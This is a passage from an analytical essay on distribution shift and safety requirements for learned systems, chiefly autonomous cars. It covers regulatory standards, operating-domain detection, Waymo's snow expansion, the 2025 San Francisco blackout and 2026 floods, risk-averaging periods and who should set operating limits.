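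These numbers are exact, but they depend on assumptions about the deployment distribution. Suppose the analysis allows one miss per million miles and assumes 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles. The model may then miss one sign in 50,000. In a suburb with 500 signs per 1,000 miles, the same model would miss ten times as many signs per mile as the analysis allows, even though every street is on the list. The 95% has a similar problem. If it is an average over all frames, a model can reach it by detecting most signs perfectly and missing one sign in twenty in every frame. Fog tends to cause such failures because it obscures the same sign in every frame.

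UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case. The National Academies describe this as a structured argument in which evidence and reasoning support each claim about safety. UL 4600 lists what the argument must address but sets no minimum level of performance, so the developer states and defends any limit on shift in the data.

Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, uses separate operating domains for the whole system and its learned part. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into requirements for the learned part. The applicant proposes the limits of the domain, and the guidance sets no general amount of shift that the system must tolerate beyond them.

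Binding rules are still being developed. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* says the consultation lasts three months and a second proposal is planned for 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

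EASA presents the proposal as a response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 10 of the act requires the data used to develop a high-risk system to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness throughout the system's life, and as much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in its environment. Both articles describe the required amounts only in words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently". The act leaves the details to technical standards and, for aircraft and road vehicles, to the rules of each sector.

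Texts that cover everything from braking systems to recruitment software can reasonably omit a number for how much shift a system must tolerate, since a radius would mean something different for each. But without one, two manufacturers can comply with the same text while preparing for very different amounts of shift.

### The domain that the network has learned

Ryan and McDermid, of the University of York, think the list of conditions is a weak foundation. It describes what people find difficult, such as fog and rain, whereas a neural network processes arrays of numbers. They show a picture of street art on a building that a widely used detector labelled as a bus. They also cite a test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018 after repeatedly changing its classification of her. No entry for weather or road type would have ruled out either scene. In their view,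 tightening the list and testing more unusual cases will close a few gaps but may leave engineers falsely confident.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), also from York, uses a traffic-sign detector for European roads to show how the two domains can differ. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign despite having enough data, because the engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Checking signs against the written operating domain would reveal only the problem with the Chinese sign.

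Ryan and McDermid propose designing the system with the written list, then probing the trained network to find the conditions in which it works, and comparing those conditions with the list. Engineers would retrain the network only if a gap is dangerous and no other part of the system can compensate for it. Retraining can move the boundary of where the network works and undermine safeguards that engineers built around the old one. Ryan and McDermid say they don't know how feasible the approach is.

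The objection is sound, and the Waterbirds experiments support it, since no list of bird species would have revealed that the networks relied on the background. But a written list of conditions is still necessary for deciding when to use the system, because a regulator can't approve a region of a network's internal activity and a fleet operator can't check tomorrow's forecast against one. Evidence that the system works under the listed conditions has to come from examining the model.

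### Detecting departures and falling back

A guarantee limited to certain conditions is useful only if the system can detect when they no longer hold. The National Academies therefore want an operating-domain detector, which stops the system from operating outside its domain. For a car restricted to freeways, daytime and good weather, the detector could use satellite positioning to check the road and cameras to check the light and weather. In Hawkins's example, a simpler check rejects images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and can put the whole vehicle into a safe state, a response called the system's fallback.

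The detector makes errors too, particularly if it is itself a learned model. Let $d$ be the share of time in which conditions are outside the domain, and $m$ the share of those departures that the detector misses. The total risk per hour is then

$$R = (1-d)\, r_{\text{in}} + d(1-m)\, r_{\text{fallback}} + d\,m\, r_{\text{out}}$$

where the three rates are the risk inside the domain, during a fallback, and outside the domain without one. Suppose conditions leave the domain 0.1% of the time, the detector misses 1% of departures, and driving on regardless causes one death in 1,000 hours. The last term alone is one death in $10^8$ hours, the whole of Dietterich's tolerance. If the car moves to a city where conditions leave the domain 1% of the time, that term is ten times the tolerance, with the same detector. The engineer still needs an estimate of the deployment distribution to know how good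 the detector must be.

Making the detector more sensitive causes more false alarms. If it also raises the alarm during 1% of ordinary driving, only about 9% of its alarms in the first city are genuine. The rest stop the car unnecessarily, and a car stopped in traffic is a hazard.

The National Academies suggest training the detector on examples of every way to leave the domain. The measured error rate is valid only if the test examples represent the departures that will actually happen. Separate teams can reduce the risk of unrepresentative examples by collecting them independently.

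In an open world, new things also appear inside the domain, such as a kind of vehicle that did not exist when the engineers collected the data, so each learned component needs a novelty detector as well. The National Academies explain that these detectors fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its task, and may represent a new object that differs in other features as something familiar. A network that learned to tell cars from lorries by their length might treat a horse-drawn cart as a car. Dietterich reports major improvements from large vision models, but says that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. Nobody can test before deployment whether the novelties used for evaluation resemble those the system will encounter.

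A system can act cautiously when it fails to recognise something. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies propose that it slow down for a better look and keep a wide margin if the object seems able to move. Dietterich adds that operators should count near misses, since these reveal new ways of failing before anyone gets hurt. Some near misses are hard to notice, as when a pedestrian jumps aside and the car passes at the required two metres. The car's log shows no problem, although the car would have come too close had the pedestrian stood still.

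*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, August 2026) treats refusal as a statistical problem. An operator sets two requirements for a question-answering system after a covariate shift, for instance that it answers at least 60% of the questions and that at most 10% of those answers are wrong. Without the first requirement, a system could look safe by declining nearly every question. The procedure uses labelled examples from the old distribution and unlabelled questions from the new one. It either certifies, at a stated level of confidence, that the system meets both requirements or refuses to certify it.

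One version of the procedure was given the exact increase in how common each kind of question had become. It issued 583 certificates across 1,024 simulated settings. The practical version, which has to estimate this increase, issued eight. No certificate from either version was false. A method that treated its estimates as exact violated the guarantee in 662 settings, while a baseline built on distributionally robust optimisation issued no certificates. The procedure also issued no certificate for a real system when the questions changed from Wikipedia articles to news.

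Refusing to certify is right when the evidence is too thin, but an operator who gets eight certificates in 1,024 attempts will look for another way to decide. The guarantee also depends on a kind of radius, a limit on how much more common any input may become. The team proves that without further assumptions about the shift, no procedure can certify reliably across all the shifts this limit allows, however much data it has.

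### Extending the domain to snow

Operators can also apply the fallback to a whole fleet, as Waymo did when it paused its Bay Area service before forecast storms in November 2026. Over time, they want to widen the domain so that fewer conditions require a pause. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes the four steps the company is taking to do this for snow.

The first approach is to divide a broad condition into narrower ones. A single entry for snow would have to cover anything from a light dusting to a whiteout, roads with packed snow or patches of ice, and banks of snow along the kerb. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in these conditions, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

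The second step is to build a general solution. Waymo uses one driving system for all its cities, with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and heated, self-cleaning sensors. A learned model distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and the car slows down and brakes differently when it detects less grip. This partly answers the York objection, because the network learns to recognise the same categories that people use in the list, but it can't reveal a difficulty that nobody has a category for.

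Validation comes third and combines public roads, closed tracks and simulation. On the tracks, engineers make the car lose traction on ice. In simulation, they can prepare it for events such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025, which Waymo describes as once-in-100-years. Most of the evidence has to come from tracks and simulation because cars drive too few hours in snow on public roads. At 30 miles per hour, 90,000 miles of driving in snow takes 3,000 hours, a hundred-thousandth of the driving needed to confirm a rate of one death in $10^8$ hours.

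The last step is to open the service with guidelines for when the cars may operate, based on local conditions. Waymo's account doesn't include a snow depth, visibility or failure rate for those guidelines, so outsiders can't tell what the new operating limits are.

By late 2026 the plan had reached cities with snowy winters. In September, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo was gradually opening its Denver service to the public. In October, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026) covered the start of tests without a driver in Detroit. Tesla is also bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area, with cameras as their only sensors. In November, WJR said in *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) that it expected the area's snow and ice to be among the hardest tests the industry has faced.

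## Whether the required range of shifts can be fixed in advance

At some point Waymo's engineers have to choose a snow depth or a visibility at which the cars stop. There is a good argument that no amount of data or mathematics could make such a choice for them. It has five premises:

1. A robust model's guarantee covers only the distributions in its ambiguity set.
2. A safe system therefore needs a set that contains the conditions it will meet.
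3. The available data do not reveal those conditions.
4. A set large enough to contain them with certainty ruins performance under normal conditions.
5. Safety requirements consist of permitted conditions and tolerable risks, and engineers have no agreed way to translate these into a distance between distributions.

If all five premises hold, engineers can't calculate the set of shifts from data, avoid the calculation by making the set enormous, or derive its size from an existing requirement. Someone has to choose the set, partly for reasons outside engineering. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some premises are defensible only in a weaker form.

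### Objections to the premises

The guarantee ends at the edge of the ambiguity set, but a model doesn't stop working there. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, degraded 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, such as blurring them, darkening them or hiding part of the picture, each at ten levels of severity. The accuracy of five ordinary networks mostly declined gradually, though the shape of the decline varied. He also cites a speech recogniser that got 3% of words wrong on one set of news texts read aloud, 23% on speech with Indian accents and 22% on speech with real background noise. People transcribing the same recordings got 5%, 22% and 12% wrong.

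A small loss of accuracy can greatly increase risk. If a component's accuracy slips from 99.99999% to 99.9999%, it fails ten times as often, though the change would be invisible on a plot of accuracy. Lohn calculates that a classifier handling ten images per second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to fail only once in 1,000 hours, the least demanding target rate in aviation. A regulator can't rely on good performance outside the set of shifts until someone has measured it at this level of precision.

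For ordinary shifts, data can reveal something about future conditions. In the replication projects, the unrecorded part of a shift was usually no larger than the recorded part, so researchers could put a bound on it. But a 95% interval leaves out one case in twenty. That is acceptable when estimating an effect in psychology but not for a car, because its few worst hours may account for most of its risk. The bound also works poorly for a power cut, which changes hundreds of junctions for a single reason.

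Covering more conditions need not ruin normal performance either. A classifier trained to handle every possible future does no better than a coin toss, but nobody needs that much coverage, and broad training data reduce the performance lost by covering a wide range of conditions. However, rare conditions stay rare even in very large datasets. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025. At 30 miles per hour, that is about 3.3 million hours, a ninetieth of the driving needed to confirm a rate of one death in $10^8$ hours. The premise is therefore true only in a milder form: protecting against more conditions lowers normal performance somewhat, and someone has to decide how much loss to accept.

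Engineers have done the most to overcome the lack of a translation between distances and real conditions. The National Academies' scheme describes a shift by the share of time spent in each scenario, which people can interpret without a distance. Lohn suggests a cruder version for conditions that are hard to measure. Certifiers would grade situations from "near" to "very far" outside the training distribution, estimate how often each grade occurs, and set a required performance for each.

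Lohn models his approach on ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers who use it grade each hazard by its severity, how often the dangerous situation arises (its exposure) and how easily someone can control the outcome. For a life-threatening, uncontrollable hazard, Lohn puts the tolerable failure rate at roughly one per million hours if the situation is very rare, down to one per 100 million hours if it is common. Someone must judge the exposure before setting the rate, and a wrong judgement can loosen the requirement a hundredfold.

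Fallback is the most practical answer to the argument. A system that recognises an unfamiliar condition and stops safely doesn't have to handle that condition, so the ambiguity set doesn't need to cover it. Lohn accepts this for driver assistance, where a person can take over, but points out that a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger. Stopping also has to be safe in the conditions that trigger it and when many systems stop at once, and Waymo has had trouble with both.

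### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistance team and waits for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog.

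Waymo (2026) gave further details in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services. Its filing said that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above the usual level, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

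The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. It says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, according to a summary of a city hearing by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026).

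*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

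Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge". The city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes will happen. Missy Cummings, a former adviser at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "this is not an edge case" and that California loses power all the time. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions unusual "but still foreseeable" in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*.

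Waymo had foreseen dark signals and given its cars a rule for them. The company says the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. It had not prepared for so many dark signals at once. Spread over a year, 7,000 crossings would come to about 19 a day.

A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the remote team can answer 1,000 requests an hour, and 800 cars normally send 200. In a blackout, each car meets ten dark signals an hour and requests confirmation at one in five, so the cars send 1,600 requests an hour. The backlog grows by 600 an hour, so after one hour a new request waits 36 minutes. (In practice the backlog grows more slowly, because a waiting car sends no new requests.) If the cars requested confirmation at only one signal in ten, they would send 800 requests an hour and cause no lasting backlog. With twice as many cars, the backlog would return.

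Robust training doesn't usually account for this kind of failure. Its objective averages the loss over individual examples, so a crossing has the same loss whether it occurs alone or alongside hundreds of others. To include the backlog, an engineer would have to add the state of the whole fleet, such as the number of cars already waiting, to each example. Lohn makes a related point about certification. Human operators differ from one another, which makes them less likely to all fail together, and a fleet running the same software lacks that protection.

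The learned part of the system may have worked as intended. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. Waymo's remedies fit that diagnosis. An alert now warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In the example, marking the region cuts requests from one signal in five to one in ten, which helps only until the fleet grows enough to cancel the reduction.

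### The floods of November 2026

Waymo knew about the danger of flooding almost a year before its cars stalled in November 2026. In KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, the company said it had stopped its Bay Area service on 25 December 2025, five days after the blackout, because of a flash flood warning.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Operating-domain detectors are supposed to catch this kind of departure, and the car did detect the water, but it responded wrongly. On the same day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which its cars might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles.

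In May, a flood stranded another Waymo car, and the company suspended service in Atlanta and Texas (Associated Press, *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*).

On 18 November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams. Focal News reports in *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and had already scaled back operations when it stopped service that morning.

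Waymo had identified flooding as a danger, saw this storm coming and began to withdraw its cars, but some were still on the road when the water rose. The April restriction concerned faster roads, so it may not have applied to the city streets where the cars stalled. Developers can therefore include the right hazard in a list of excluded conditions and still set the limits of the exclusion incorrectly.

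Five days later, Waymo changed its operating limits. ABC News reported that the company paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storm arrived, citing the forecast, public safety advisories and unusually high tides. The objection from fallback is strongest in a case like this, because a forecast gives a fleet time to leave the streets, whereas a substation fire or an earthquake does not.

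Even with a forecast, someone has to choose how likely flooding must be before service pauses. If a reliable forecast gives a 10% chance of flooding, nine out of ten pauses at that level will be unnecessary. Waymo provides tens of thousands of paid trips a day in California. Whether a 10% chance justifies cancelling them depends on how people weigh the trips against the danger, and a better measurement of distribution shift would not settle that.

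### The period over which engineers average the risk

Both incidents were brief, and a yearly average can hide a brief danger. Suppose the tolerated risk is one death in 100 million hours of driving, the risk under normal conditions is half that, and the risk during a blackout is one death in a million hours. If blackouts fill a share $f$ of the hours, the average risk per $10^8$ hours meets the limit when

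$$(1-f) \times 0.5 + f \times 100 \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \quad f \le \frac{0.5}{99.5} \approx 0.5\%$$

That allows about 44 hours of blackout a year. One 11-hour blackout, the length of the period in Waymo's filing, uses a quarter of that. The table gives the average risk for a car in the affected area if this is the only blackout in each period. The last column gives the KL divergence between the mix of hours in that period and the mix over the year.

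| Averaging period | Share of hours in blackout | Deaths per $10^8$ hours | Shift from the yearly mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.13% | 0.62 | 0 nats |
| Quarter | 0.50% | 1.0 | 0.003 nats |
| Month | 1.5% | 2.0 | 0.024 nats |
| Day | 46% | 46 | 2.4 nats |
| The blackout itself | 100% | 100 | 6.7 nats |

The same car on the same roads meets the limit over a year, just meets it over a quarter and exceeds it a hundredfold during the blackout. The averaging period also determines how large an ambiguity set the engineer needs. The engineer needs no protection against this change in the mix if the requirement must hold over each year, but needs a set that reaches 2.4 nats from the yearly mix if it must hold every day. To meet the limit during the blackout, the developer would have to make driving in a blackout a hundred times safer or stop the cars in a safe place.

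One argument for the yearly average is that when deaths occur is irrelevant if only their total number matters. With these invented rates, 829 cars driving for 11 hours would cause about 0.009 expected deaths, and money spent on preventing them might save more lives elsewhere.

This reasoning assumes that the risk per hour in a blackout doesn't depend on how many cars are caught in it. The backlog in San Francisco makes that doubtful, because the cars shared the same remote staff and blocked the same streets while the city needed more ambulances than usual (the fire department received 58% more calls than on an average day). Engineers would miss this effect if they measured the rate only at single dark junctions. If the risk in a citywide blackout is ten times the rate assumed above, the yearly average rises to 1.8 and the system fails even when the risk is averaged over a year.

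Averaging over places has a similar effect. If a fleet is spread equally over ten cities and one of them has the blackout, the fleet's average for that day falls from 46 to about 5, although people in the blacked-out city are no safer. A limit of one death in $10^8$ hours is therefore incomplete without the period, the area and the group of vehicles it applies to.

One alternative is to limit the risk of failure during each blackout. Lohn notes that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, has a separate scale for systems that are seldom used, and its strictest level allows one failure in 10,000 uses. This kind of limit would stop good performance in quiet months from offsetting failures during a blackout. It would also remove the need to predict how often blackouts occur, though not how severe they will be.

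### Who could decide

The developer currently makes most of these choices because it knows the system best and controls it from hour to hour. In its filing, Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC to address in that proceeding. It also opposed being required to publish later changes to its operating domain, since the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already posts a description of each company's domain.

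Outsiders can't check the developer's choices without its data. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars or to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA. Anyone who wants to calculate the backlog in the next blackout needs that ratio. The developer also has an interest in a wide domain because it earns the fares, while some of the harm from disabled cars falls on bus passengers and patients waiting for an ambulance.

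Regulators have recently taken more power over the range of conditions a fleet may face. Rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require developers to submit a safety case and allow the department to limit a fleet's size and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. The power to limit fleet size matters most for a failure like the backlog, which depends on how many cars need help at once.

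In November 2026, the DMV used its authority to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone and another apparently tried to get past a police traffic break. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo stressed that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

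The DMV could narrow the domain without measuring any distance between distributions, but it acted only after cars had failed. It had also imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, but the problem recurred. Construction zones were another condition everyone had foreseen.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Cummings also says the blackout shows a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance. The DMV's new rules set standards for remote staff and require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. In December 2025, one city employee spent 53 minutes on the hotline, mostly on hold.

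San Francisco's proposal best fits the blackout. The city wants the state to require each company to write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, and to revise it as the fleet or service area grows. City agencies would comment on the drafts, receive data on where and for how long cars had stopped, and test the plans with the companies in exercises. Smith supports a larger role for local officials, whom he describes as often among the best informed and least empowered people in the field. Koopman has suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's own test sites. A drill can reveal a shortage of remote staff that would not show up in millions of miles of ordinary driving.

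Insurers could influence the range by, for instance, charging more to cover a service that keeps running in storms. But they would face the same shortage of data on rare, citywide events, and premiums reflect only harms that lead to claims, which a delayed ambulance or a blocked bus may never do. Lohn lists liability and recalls among the existing ways of making products safer, but companies usually face them only after a defect is discovered.

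People share the streets with these cars whether or not they ride in them, and they have a say mainly through elected officials. It is not always clear how much say those officials have. On 22 November, the day before the second pause began, San Francisco's mayor announced that Waymo had "agreed" to pause (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*), while the company said it was acting "proactively". Under the new DMV rules, local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the companies must direct them to leave within two minutes. This helps during an emergency, but it doesn't let a city decide in advance which emergencies a fleet must be able to handle.

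The most reasonable arrangement would be for developers to supply failure rates and staffing figures, cities to describe the emergencies they expect, and regulators to set the tolerable risk and the averaging period. They could then agree on a requirement, for example that a fleet of 800 cars must clear all junctions within ten minutes of a power cut to a third of the city. Engineers could test this in a drill, and the DMV could shrink the fleet if the cars failed. Someone would still have to justify preparing for a power cut to only a third of the city, since an earthquake could black out all of it.
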